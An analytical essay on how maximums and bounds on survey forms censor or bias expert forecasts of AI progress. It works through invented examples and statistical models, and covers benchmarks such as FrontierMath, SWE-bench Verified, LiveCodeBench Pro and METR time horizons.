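If 20% of the answers on the shorter form are at 2050 and the rest look the same, the maximum has only hidden the late answers. If only 8% are at 2050 and the median moves from about 2039 to about 2035, as in the fourth column, the range seems to have changed people's answers.

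The last column also has 8% at 2050 and an earlier median, but nobody in it changed an answer. Thirteen of the 20 people who expected a date after 2050 disliked the form and skipped the question, and the remaining seven make up 8% of the 87 answers. This is truncation, but it looks very much like a range effect from the percentages alone. For readers to tell the two apart, the survey has to report how many people in each group left the question blank. The groups of earlier answers also keep their original proportions of 20 to 35 to 25 in the last column, but not in the fourth.

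In real results, a stated maximum will often both change some answers and hide how late others would have been. If 14% of the answers were at 2050 instead of the expected 20%, and nobody skipped the question, the range would have moved at least 6% of the group below the maximum while hiding the later answers of others. The whole distribution matters, because the share at 2050 could also be exactly 20% if some people moved down from the maximum and equally many moved up to it.

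Round numbers complicate the comparison because many people like to answer 2050, even on a form that ends in 2100. Suppose 7% do so and another 20% give a later year. If the maximum only censors later answers, 27% should answer 2050 on a form that ends there. An analyst who forgot the 7% would expect only 20% and would think that the maximum had attracted the rest.

The test also needs more people than many expert surveys have. With 100 people on each form, a gap between 20% and 8% is about 2.5 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With 50 people on each form it is about 1.8 times, and researchers usually want a ratio of at least 2. The ECB's survey in May 2009 had 52 participants, so an even split would have put 26 on each form and given a ratio of about 1.3. Researchers could still learn something from a small panel by repeating the test over many questions,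 giving each person the lower maximum on some and the higher maximum on others.

Asking everyone to fill in both forms would require fewer participants, but people who have just answered 2070 on the form with the later maximum will remember that answer when they see the other form.

How the form displays the maximum also matters. If a list gets more intervals when its maximum rises, the test mixes the effect of the maximum with the effect of the extra intervals. A text box avoids this, because two versions can be identical except for one sentence stating the latest permitted year. A box that rejects late years without announcing a limit should come closest to pure censoring, since most respondents would never learn of the limit. A chart whose axis ends in 2050 shows respondents a limit that could influence their answers.

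A difference between the groups shows that answers depend on the range, but not that the longer form is right, because its range may have pulled people toward later years. A third group with no stated maximum would help, though people sometimes enter implausible numbers when there is no limit.

### Evidence from a single survey

Most readers of a published forecast have only one survey with one maximum. They can look for signs that answers at the maximum stand for later or larger ones, but they are much less likely to detect a range effect among the other answers.

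A follow-up question probably gives the best evidence of this kind. It asks respondents what they would have entered if the form had allowed any year or "never". If most people who entered 2050 then give a later year, the maximum was cutting off their forecasts. The follow-up should go to everyone, because asking only the people who entered the maximum suggests something is wrong with their answers. Interviewers for the Michigan Survey of Consumers, for example, ask people to confirm their answer if they expect prices to change by more than 5%. Boctor and colleagues think this may narrow the range of answers, and they left the confirmation step out of their own survey.

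People still remember the form's range when they answer even a good follow-up question. An expert who would have written 2090 on a blank page may say 2060 after seeing a form that ends in 2050. Her answer shows that the form truncated her forecast, but it may understate by how much.

Written rationales can help show what a forecaster meant by entering the maximum. If she enters 2100 and writes that the milestone will never happen, she has clearly used the maximum as a substitute for "never". If she instead explains how she arrived at a date around the end of the century, she probably means 2100. Rationales can occasionally reveal a range effect too, such as when someone admits to picking a year near the middle because she had no idea. But many people write no rationale, and those who write one may have thought harder about their answers than the rest. People may also not notice that the range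 influenced them, so a rationale that doesn't mention the range is weak evidence that the range had no effect.

Tied quantiles are easier to find because they require no extra questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 2060 as her 25% quantile and 2100 as both her median and her 75% quantile. Taken literally, her answers put at most 50% of her probability before 2100 and at least 75% on 2100 or earlier, which leaves at least 25% on 2100 itself. Hardly anyone believes that, so her upper quantiles are almost certainly later than 2100, unless she was careless or rushed.

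Counting ties misses many censored answers, because a forecaster with only one quantile at the maximum produces no tie. Ties are also much weaker evidence of censoring when the maximum is a logical bound, since anyone who thinks a perfect score is likely should enter 100% for both quantiles. It then matters whether a perfect score is plausible.

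## What data cleaning, curve fitting and averaging do to answers at the maximum

Before publishing a figure, researchers clean the answers, often fit curves to them, and combine them into one number. Murphy and colleagues describe these steps for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the monthly survey they run for the Forecasting Research Institute. In its first three surveys, the panel had 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. It also included 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions and took the median expert 44 minutes.

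### Cleaning the answers

The LEAP form is designed to reject impossible values, such as a share of 130%. But panelists can sometimes edit a forecast after the form has checked it, so a few impossible values get through. Murphy and colleagues clip these to the nearest limit. They also remove a panelist's forecast for a question if its quantiles ever fall as the probability level rises.

If the steps are run in the order listed, clipping comes before the check that quantiles are in order, and could hide a mistake. Suppose a forecaster edits her 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles to 130, 120 and 110. These are in the wrong order, but clipping changes all three to the maximum of 100, so they pass the check. Her confused answer then looks like a forecast that gives the maximum at least a 75% chance.

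Murphy and colleagues also adjust some forecasts that are possible as numbers but make no sense for the question. The best score so far on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 19%. That record can't fall, so they raise any lower forecast to 19%. For an index of employment in different occupations, they lower any forecast above +4,000 percentage points to that figure.

All these checks together adjust or exclude less than 1% of forecasts, but that figure doesn't measure censoring. Suppose 40 of 200 panelists want to enter more than the maximum. The form rejects their numbers, so they enter the maximum instead, and one of them later manages to change her answer to an impossible value. The researchers clip only that forecast, 0.5% of the total, although the form has censored 20% of the panel. Someone who sees the maximum and never tries to exceed it doesn't count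 as adjusted either.

The figure also covers all the questions together. If the researchers adjusted 15% of the answers to one question in twenty and none of the answers to the rest, they would have adjusted only 0.75% of all answers.

Researchers can instead ask forecasters about their extreme answers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, set a plausible range for each outcome, such as −2% to 30% for annual economic growth, but didn't show it to participants. They emailed experts whose forecasts fell outside the range and invited them to correct any mistakes, but told them to leave the forecasts unchanged if they were intentional. If an economist expected 40% growth, that forecast could stay in the data at 40%.

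Some questions in the same survey gave extreme answers a second meaning. Participants who thought a growth question would become invalid, for example because human economic activity had ceased, were to enter −100% and explain why. On unemployment, they were to enter 0% if they expected nobody to be working or looking for work. Read literally, that answer means that everyone who wants a job has one. An analyst has to find such answers before averaging. If 49 people forecast growth of 2.5% and one enters −100%, the mean falls from 2.5% to 0.45%.

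### Fitting a curve to one forecaster's answers

A forecaster's three quantiles don't give her probability for every possible outcome. To fill in the rest, Murphy and colleagues choose a family of curves and look for the one whose quantiles have the smallest sum of squared differences from her answers. They use the Beta family for quantities with limits on both sides, such as percentages, and the Gamma family for quantities with a limit on only one side, such as private investment in AI.

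A Beta curve spreads its probability smoothly between 0% and 100%, with none concentrated at either endpoint. A perfect score therefore has zero probability, even if the forecaster put several quantiles at 100%, and the curve's median can be extremely close to 100% but never equal to it.

The mismatch can also distort the rest of the curve. In an invented example, a forecaster enters 90%, 100% and 100%, and an analyst tries two Beta curves, curve A with shape parameters of 1 and 0.125 and curve B with 0.1 and about 0.026.

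| | Forecaster's answers | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% quantile | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Median | 100 | 99.6 | 99.999998 |
| 75% quantile | 100 | 99.998 | almost exactly 100 |
| Chance of exactly 100% | at least 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a score below 10% | at most 25% | 1.3% | 17% |

Curve B matches the three answers better, but it also gives a 17% chance to a score below 10%, which is a strange belief to attribute to someone so optimistic. Even smaller shape parameters can improve the match further while moving more probability toward zero. No curve is best, so the result depends on where the software stops searching.

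Murphy and colleagues describe no special treatment for quantiles at a limit, though they warn that their curves may be less reliable in the tails. It's hard to say how much this affects their published curves, but it doesn't affect the medians they report, which come directly from the forecasters' answers.

A one-inflated Beta curve fits the example better. It assigns some probability to exactly 100% and spreads the rest over lower scores. The forecaster's answers require the probability of exactly 100% to be between 50% and 75%, but don't narrow it further.

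The analyst needs a different correction for a chosen bound. Suppose a panelist's 75% quantile for the employment index is +10,000 points, and the researchers lower it to +4,000. A Gamma curve fitted to the lowered value gives about a 25% chance to values above +4,000, although the panelist thinks the chance is greater. The analyst could instead treat the value as "at least 4,000" and penalize a curve only if its 75% quantile is below 4,000.

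Surveys that ask for probabilities of intervals have a similar problem when the last interval is open. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance to economic growth of 0% to 2%, a 35% chance to 2% to 4%, and a 20% chance to "4% or more". Her median must be between 2% and 4%. Her mean is at least 1.5%, but it has no upper limit because the top interval has none. If the analyst assumes that growth can't exceed 8%, the mean can be at most 3.9%, but an assumed limit of 20% raises that to 6.3%.

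Choosing an endpoint for the open interval so that the curve's mean matches the forecaster's single best guess could build optimism into the curve. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared forecasters' single predictions of US growth and inflation with their probability distributions. Most single predictions were close to the center of the same person's distribution, but they tended to be more favorable to the economy than the distribution's mean, median or mode.

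### Fitting a curve to many people's answers

Analysts also fit curves to answers from many people, for example to find out whether economists give lower forecasts than computer scientists. A common method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the recorded answers most probable. A single answer of exactly 0% or 100% prevents this method from working with a Beta curve. The curve's height at that point is usually zero or infinite, so the likelihood cannot be used to compare curves.

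*Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses* (Kosmidis and Zeileis, 2024) illustrates the problem with a reading test taken by 44 children, 13 of whom got a perfect score. A popular solution, which Smithson and Verkuilen proposed in 2006, moves every score slightly toward the middle. With 44 children, 100% becomes about 98.9%, and the Beta curve can be fitted again.

But the size of this adjustment is arbitrary, and it can change the conclusion. Kosmidis and Zeileis tested whether the relationship between IQ and reading scores differed between children with and without dyslexia. The evidence for a difference ranged from weak to strong depending on how far they moved the scores, and it was weaker when they moved them less.

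A one-inflated Beta model avoids the adjustment by separately modeling who gets exactly 100%. Kosmidis and Zeileis think this makes sense if a different process produces the perfect scores, but they doubt that one does on a reading test. A child with a perfect score can read well enough to complete every task, and may differ only slightly from a child who scores 98%.

A censored model uses a single curve that can extend beyond the maximum, U. If f is the height of the curve and F(U) is the probability it gives to values below U, then:

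- an answer x below the maximum contributes f(x) to the likelihood
- an answer at the maximum contributes 1 − F(U), the probability of everything from U upward

The model multiplies these contributions together. It accounts for the pile-up at U by giving enough probability to values at or above U, rather than by making the curve high at exactly U.

For forecasts, the choice of model depends on why people answered at the maximum. On a form ending in 2100, someone who expects an event in 2110 differs only slightly from someone who expects it in 2090, so a censored model suits them both. Someone who enters 2100 because she thinks the event is impossible holds a different kind of belief, and an inflated model can treat her answer separately. A group with both kinds of people would need a combination of the two models.

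On a percentage scale, nobody can expect a score above 100%. A censored model can still make sense if the part of the curve above 100% represents ability beyond what the test requires. Kosmidis and Zeileis' model lets a Beta curve extend past both ends of the scale and treats everything beyond an end as an answer at that end. It estimates from the data how far the curve extends.

Kim, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression*, compared three models on the same reading data. The inflated model had a mean squared error of 0.0696, against 0.0114 for Kosmidis and Zeileis' model and 0.0130 for the paper's own model. Kim and colleagues think the inflated model did badly because every perfect score came from a child without dyslexia, so it couldn't reliably estimate how much dyslexia changed the chance of a perfect score. The same could happen in an expert survey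 if, say, only employees of AI companies answered 100%.

Kim and colleagues' own model stretches the Beta curve very slightly past 0% and 100% and cuts off the excess. The curve then has a usable height at both ends, and it matched the children with perfect scores very closely. But it still assigns no separate probability to exactly 100%, so it can't estimate how likely a perfect score is.

### Averaging a group that runs past the form

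In a larger invented example, researchers ask many experts how many years will pass before some event. The experts' best guesses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. The median guess is 12 years and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1, so about two-thirds of the guesses are between 4 and 33 years.

The form accepts no answer above 25 years. About 23% of the experts expect a longer wait, and they all enter 25. The table shows how different ways of handling these answers affect the summary figures.

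| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the experts believe | 12.0 | 19.8 | 43 | 25.9 |
| Recorded answers, with 23% at 25 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 25 | 8.3 |
| Answers at 25 dropped | 8.9 | 10.2 | 20 | 6.2 |
| Lognormal curve treating each 25 as exact | 10.5 | 14.5 | 29 | 13.9 |
| Lognormal curve from a censored model | 12.0 | 19.8 | 43 | 25.9 |

As with the ten revenue guesses, the maximum lowers the mean but not the median, and dropping the answers at the maximum lowers both. The 90th percentile of the recorded answers equals the maximum.

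Fitting an ordinary lognormal curve also lowers the median, to 10.5 years. The fit treats people who expect 30 or 60 years as if they expected exactly 25, and sets the curve's center and width accordingly. In this case, simply taking the middle answer gives a more accurate median than fitting the curve.

The censored model recovers all the original figures, but only because the beliefs were lognormal and the group was large. In a real survey, nobody can check the shape of the curve beyond 25 years. The group's true mean would be 13.8 years if all the experts at the maximum expected 26 years and 54.1 if they all expected 200, while the median would be 12 in both cases. The recorded answers would be identical, so the mean from a censored model depends heavily on an assumption about the forecasts beyond the maximum.

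Truncation doesn't change the median as long as answers at the maximum make up less than half of the total weight, which may differ from their share of respondents. Murphy and colleagues give some panelists more weight so that the panel better represents the experts they set out to survey. In the first survey, employees of top AI labs were 8% of the respondents but 16% of the weighted group. If they all answered at the maximum and nobody else did, weighting would double the share of answers at the maximum from 8% to 16%.

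The way analysts count ties can also change the published size of a pile-up. To report how many experts expect a FrontierMath score of at least 90%, Murphy and colleagues average the share of forecasts at or above 90% with the share strictly above it, so each forecast of exactly 90% counts as half a forecast. At the maximum, this method would understate the pile-up by half. If 20% of experts answered 100%, the method would give 10%, because no forecast can be above 100%.

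### Averaging probabilities of 100%

Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 80%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 100%. Their median is 95% and their mean is 93%. An analyst can also combine the probabilities by averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 80% becomes about 1.4 and 95% about 2.9.

The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so when analysts average forecasts as log-odds, one expert who answers 100% makes the average 100%, unless another answers 0%, in which case the average is undefined. Analysts can avoid this by replacing 100% with a slightly lower number, but they have to choose that number.

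| Each 100% becomes | Log-odds average | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.9% | 92.6% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 98.3% | 93.0% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.3% | 93.0% | 95% |

Replacing the two answers of 100% with 99.9% instead of 99% barely affects the mean, but it cuts the log-odds estimate of the chance that the event won't happen from 4.1% to 1.7%. The experts' answers don't show which replacement is right. Dropping the two answers gives a log-odds average of 89.8%, which is below the median because only the less confident experts remain.

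Forecasts of 0% cause the same problem at the other end of the scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts on existential risk. Some superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. An analyst who averages log-odds has to drop or replace those zeros, and for such small risks the choice could make the result several times larger or smaller.

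### Why disagreement looks smaller near a limit

Murphy and colleagues also measure how much their experts disagree. They pool all the experts' fitted curves into one distribution, then split its variance into the average variance of the individual curves, which reflects how unsure each expert is, and the variance between the experts' means, which reflects how much they disagree. Across all the questions with quantiles, uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variance and disagreement for 51%.

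A stated maximum can reduce both parts. In the lognormal example, it reduces the standard deviation of the experts' guesses from 25.9 years to 8.3. The middle half of the guesses still runs from 6.1 to 23.6 years, because that whole range is below the maximum of 25.

The range containing the middle half of the forecasts can mislead if forecasts move closer to the maximum. Suppose every expert in the group later doubles her estimate. The middle half of their estimates then spans 34.9 years instead of 17.4. But on a form that still stops at 25 years, the recorded range runs from 12.2 to 25, so its width falls to 12.8 years. In the published figures, the experts would appear to agree more, although their estimates had moved further apart.

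A logical bound also compresses forecasts, even when it censors nobody. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of a Beta curve with mean μ is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ measures how concentrated the curve is. With φ at 9, a forecaster's standard deviation is about 16 percentage points when her mean is 50%, but only about 5 when it is 97%. The curve is narrower because there is little room above 97% and a high mean leaves little probability for low scores, so she may be no better at predicting the outcome than she was at 50%.

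This compression is partly real, because forecasts of 97% and 99% are only two percentage points apart. But the forecaster who says 97% expects three times as many failures as the one who says 99%. A survey that reports only the standard deviation in percentage points would show almost no disagreement between them.

### Charts that stop before the data do

Sometimes a maximum applies only to the chart, and higher forecasts remain in the data. In the full report on the existential risk tournament, some charts of individual forecasts end slightly above the 95th percentile of all participants' answers. One reader concluded from such a chart that the highest superforecaster estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2030 was 10%. The highest estimate in the tournament's first stage was 21.9%.

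Shortening the axis didn't change any forecasts, so a mean or standard deviation calculated from the data would still include the 21.9%. Clipping that forecast to 10% instead would have lowered both figures.

If a chart shows every answer as a dot, clipped data usually appear as a row of dots at the limit, while a shortened axis leaves out the highest dots. A chart that shows only medians and quartiles may look the same in either case, so readers need the notes or the raw data to find out what happened to the highest forecasts.

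## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100%

In the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel to forecast the highest accuracy any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The question covered the benchmark's first three tiers, which run from problems for very strong undergraduates to problems for specialists. It left out Tier 4, a newer set of research-level problems. Panelists saw the best score so far, 19%, and gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each date.

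| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: median forecast | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Experts: middle half of the medians | 27.3–37.5% | 41.3–70% | 60–90% |
| Experts: median 25% and 75% quantiles | 23.3% and 41.3% | 38% and 70% | 51.6% and 93% |
| Public: median forecast | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Public: middle half of the medians | 22–35% | 28–50% | 35–70% |
| Public: median 25% and 75% quantiles | 20% and 35% | 28% and 50% | 36% and 65% |

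Superforecasters gave forecasts similar to the experts'.

The middle half of the experts' medians spans 29 points for 2027 and only 30 points for 2030, although forecasts should differ more for a date three years later. The public's forecasts are further from 100%, and their spread grows from 22 points to 35. The share of problems that experts expect to remain unsolved suggests that their disagreement grows too, although the 100% limit leaves little room for it to show in the scores. Across the middle half of experts, that share ranges from 30% to 59% for 2027, a factor of two, and from 10% to 40% for 2030, a factor of four.

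### How many experts could have answered 100%

Murphy and colleagues don't report how many experts gave 100% as their median for 2030, but two of their figures limit the number. The top quarter of the experts' medians starts at 90%, so at least 25% of experts answered 90% or more. Yet Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of experts, and 6% of the public, expect FrontierMath to be saturated by then, meaning a score of at least 90%.

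The two figures differ because an answer of exactly 90% counts as only half in the 23%. If a is the share of experts above 90% and b is the share at exactly 90%, then:

- a + b is at least 25%
- a + b/2 is 23%

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that b/2 is at least 2%. At least 4% of experts therefore answered exactly 90%, and at most 21% gave a higher number, including any who answered 100%. At the other extreme, nobody went above 90% and 46% of experts answered exactly that. The share expecting saturation, as Murphy and colleagues define it, could be anywhere from 25% to 46%. (These limits assume that both figures use the same weights for the panelists, and rounding could shift them by a point or so.)

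A cluster of forecasts at 90% could be due to rounding. It could also reflect an unofficial maximum, if some experts think scores stall near 90% because the remaining problems are broken or not worth the effort.

Answers of 100% are probably more common among the 75% quantiles. Half of the experts put that quantile at 93% or higher for 2030.

### Different beliefs behind the same 100%

The best score achieved on a fixed test can't fall, so a forecaster who expects a perfect score by a certain date must also forecast 100% for every later date. These four forecasters are invented.

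| Expects a perfect score in | Answer for end of 2025 | Answer for end of 2027 | Answer for end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| early 2026 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| late 2027 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 2030 | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 2035 | 25% | 45% | 75% |

The first three forecasters disagree by about four years on when a perfect score will be reached, but they give the same answer for 2030. Asking about several dates helps distinguish them, since the third forecaster's answer for 2027 differs from that of the first two. The first two differ only in their answers for 2025, which don't show when either expects a perfect score.

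The cap also hides what forecasters expect AI to do beyond the test. One forecaster might expect a system that can barely solve the hardest FrontierMath problem, while another expects one that settles famous open questions. A different LEAP question, on the probability that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, captures some of this difference. These are seven major mathematical problems, of which people have solved one. For 2030, the median expert said 20%, and the middle half of experts ranged from 10% to 50%. Two experts who both answer 100% on FrontierMath could be at opposite ends of that range.

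### Why a perfect score may be out of reach

Some benchmark problems have a wrong answer key or are too ambiguous to have one right answer. A system that solves such a problem correctly can still lose the point, so the effective ceiling, the highest score a system could get by reasoning correctly, is below 100%.

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had such errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) assumed 10%, a deliberately cautious figure. Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released a corrected version the following month. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems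 and 5 removed ones, so Epoch changed or dropped 128 of the original 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%.

This table shows what a system would score if it never got credit for a broken problem.

| Share of sound problems solved | No broken problems | 7% broken | A third broken | 43% broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% | 60% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 93% | 67% | 57% |

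The real ceiling of the original version was probably higher than 57%, because some of the corrected errors may have been harmless, and a system can sometimes guess what an ambiguous problem meant or make the same mistake as the problem's author. But the errors did lower scores. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

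Broken problems can also be mistaken for problems that are too hard. Epoch AI reported that by October 2025, AI models had solved 57% of the private problems at least once across more than a hundred runs. Epoch guessed that more runs of the same models would raise this to 70% at most. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the remaining 20% were likely out of reach for current models. Given what the later review found, correct answers to many of that 20% would probably have been marked wrong.

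In the summer of 2025, a panelist who knew of the 7% error estimate should have treated 93% as roughly the highest score a sound system could get. But the survey's background text didn't mention errors, so many panelists probably never considered them. Someone who answered 100% may have meant that AI would be able to do everything the test asks, or may have expected Epoch to repair the test. Both beliefs are reasonable, but neither is a forecast that a system will match every answer in the original key.

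Even if a test contains no errors, occasional mistakes by a model can keep its score below 100%. The corrected version has 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. A system that solves each with 99% probability, independently of the others, has only a 6% chance of solving them all. At 99.9%, the chance is 75%. But the LEAP question is about the best score by any model, and at 99% per problem, the chance of at least one perfect run in twenty is about 70%. So unreliability alone doesn't make 100% an absurd forecast.

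Near-perfect scores do occur. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims scores of 100% on the benchmark ExploitBench and 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Epoch's correction had changed or removed 19 of Tier 4's original 50 problems, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. If OpenAI used only the private ones, 98% means 40 out of 41, and the only higher score possible is 100%.

### Grading forecasts after the test has changed

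Murphy and colleagues wrote a rule for any change to the FrontierMath problems other than the addition of Tier 4. The Forecasting Research Institute will pay to test frontier models on the original version from April 2025. If that isn't possible, it will decide the result itself with advice from at least three outside experts. Epoch's correction seems to trigger this rule for the 2027 and 2030 forecasts.

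The rule is fair to panelists because it grades them on the test they were asked about, but it also makes the broken problems count again. Suppose a third of the original problems cannot be solved by any sound system, and AI can solve all the others by the end of 2030. The score would be 67%. A panelist who answered 100% because she expected this level of ability would be 33 points too high, while one who answered 65% because he expected progress to slow down would be only 2 points too low.

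The median expert's forecast of 75% for 2030 could be too high for the original version, for the same reason. It is more likely to be too low for the corrected version, since OpenAI already claims 98% on the harder Tier 4.

A system that had seen the answer key during training could score above the effective ceiling by repeating the key's mistakes. The rules also let the institute adjust or disqualify a result if there is evidence that such exposure raised it substantially.

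Scores near the maximum may also go unmeasured, because developers have little reason to keep running a saturated benchmark that no longer distinguishes between their systems. One panelist wrote that progress between 2028 and 2031 would depend entirely on whether AI companies still found it economically useful to improve on FrontierMath. If nobody reports a FrontierMath score in the year before a forecast date, the institute again decides the result with the help of experts. If the last measured score is 93%, for example, nobody will know whether the best system of 2030 would have scored 95% or 100%, and expert judgment will determine the grades of everyone who forecast a score in that range.

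### Whether the cap explains the misses

At the end of 2025, the first forecast date, the best FrontierMath score was 40.7% by Epoch AI's count. The median expert forecast was 31%, and the median public forecast was 27%. More than three-quarters of the experts gave median forecasts below the actual score.

The forecasts were too low because the experts underestimated progress. In August 2025, around the time the survey ended, the best score had already reached 29%. The 100% cap can't have lowered the forecasts, since an expert who expected 40% could enter 40%. A range effect doesn't explain the low forecasts either, because a pull toward the middle of the scale, at 50%, would have raised them.

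The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey collected answers from 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Their median forecast, made a year ahead for the same benchmark and date, was 40%, almost exactly right. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows a similar estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters, though some of them may have updated their forecasts late in the year. Both groups and the LEAP experts were forecasting a score with a maximum of 100%, so the maximum can't explain why the LEAP experts' forecasts differed from the others.

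The starting scores may explain part of the difference between the two surveys' forecasts. The AI 2025 survey gave 24% as the best score after OpenAI announced its o3 model, based on OpenAI's own tests, while LEAP gave 19%, based on Epoch's. The groups also held different views. Half of the AI 2025 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts also followed the news closely. According to Epoch, the median forecast made before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterward was about 10% above it.

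LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on its hard section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. That score matched the forecast for five years ahead and was still 67 points below the maximum.

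A reader pointed out under the institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the question was asked, the best models had solved one each, but the four leading models had solved three different problems between them. A forecaster who considered the models together would have started from 20% instead of 7%. This is unrelated to the cap, but it shows that a difference of a few problems can produce a large error in percentage points.

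The AI 2025 survey also covered three other benchmarks scored in percent, and the results on all three were closer to 100%.

| Benchmark | Best score given at first | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

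The highest median forecast, for SWE-bench Verified, is the only one that was clearly too high. If the maximum held forecasts down, it should have lowered that one the most. A general pull toward 50% doesn't fit the forecasts either. A forecaster who believed 82% but answered 62% on Cybench would have been pulled 62.5% of the way to 50%. With the same pull, she would answer 88% on SWE-bench Verified only if she believed the score would be about 151%.

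To explain the forecasts, Epoch AI looked at the reasons that a few dozen respondents wrote down. On Cybench, many hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, some pointed out that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start climbing, and so forecast scores near 90%, roughly where Epoch thinks the benchmark saturates. The forecasts for this benchmark seem to gather around a ceiling that forecasters inferred from experience, about 10 points below the stated maximum.

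Epoch doubts that the true ceiling was so low that broken problems held the result at 81%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. The early error estimate for FrontierMath was far off, which weakens the first reason. The second isn't conclusive either, because the benchmark's tasks come from real software projects on GitHub. A model may have seen the accepted fix in training and could therefore pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions.

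Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the result. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the usable ranges contained it, so the nearby maximum hadn't made them too narrow. On Cybench, only 70% did. But fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Forecasters can exceed a logical bound when it isn't obvious, as some did for RE-Bench, the fifth benchmark in the survey. RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning tasks, scored so that 0 is the quality of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts. Systems can score above 1, but each task has a theoretical maximum, and the average of the seven maximums is 1.82. Some respondents predicted a score above 1.82. They may have disagreed with the maximums, but Epoch suspects that they hadn't considered them. These impossible answers did little harm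 to the group's median forecast, which was 1.1, close to the result of 1.13.

The result of 1.13 came from only five of the seven tasks. The maximum for those five could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two were left out. Whether a forecast of 1.9 could have come true therefore depended on a choice the testers made afterward.

In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions, 38 of which had results by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, including on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

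These misses need cautious interpretation, because a result near the maximum leaves little room for forecasts to be too high. One LEAP panelist recalled that the best score on MATH rose from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. When the result is 90%, a forecast can be up to 90 points too low but at most 10 points too high. Judging forecasters only on benchmarks that ended up near 100% would therefore show mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters had no general tendency to guess low. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are better evidence of underestimation, because those results were below 50% and forecasts had more room to be too high than too low.

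### When the outcome is cut off too

Some measures of AI ability have no logical maximum but are reliable only up to a limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert three hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. If a system succeeds on nearly all the tasks in a test, the results can't show how much longer a task would have to be before the system started to fail.

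In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

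The measurement limit can't have lowered these medians, because all of them are far below 16 hours. It may not affect the outcome either, since the record would have to double about every three months to get from 3.1 hours in early May to 16 by the end of December. The 50% horizon will reach the limit sooner, because a system can handle longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time.

If a 50% horizon passes the limit and is known only to be at least 16 hours, some forecasts can still be compared. Suppose two people gave medians of 4 and 10 hours. Under the pinball loss, the penalty for a median that is too low is half its distance from the outcome, so the second person's penalty is smaller by exactly 3, whether the true horizon is 17 hours or 170. Medians of 20 and 40 hours can't be ranked, because the first is better only if the true horizon is below 30 hours, and the test can't determine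 that.

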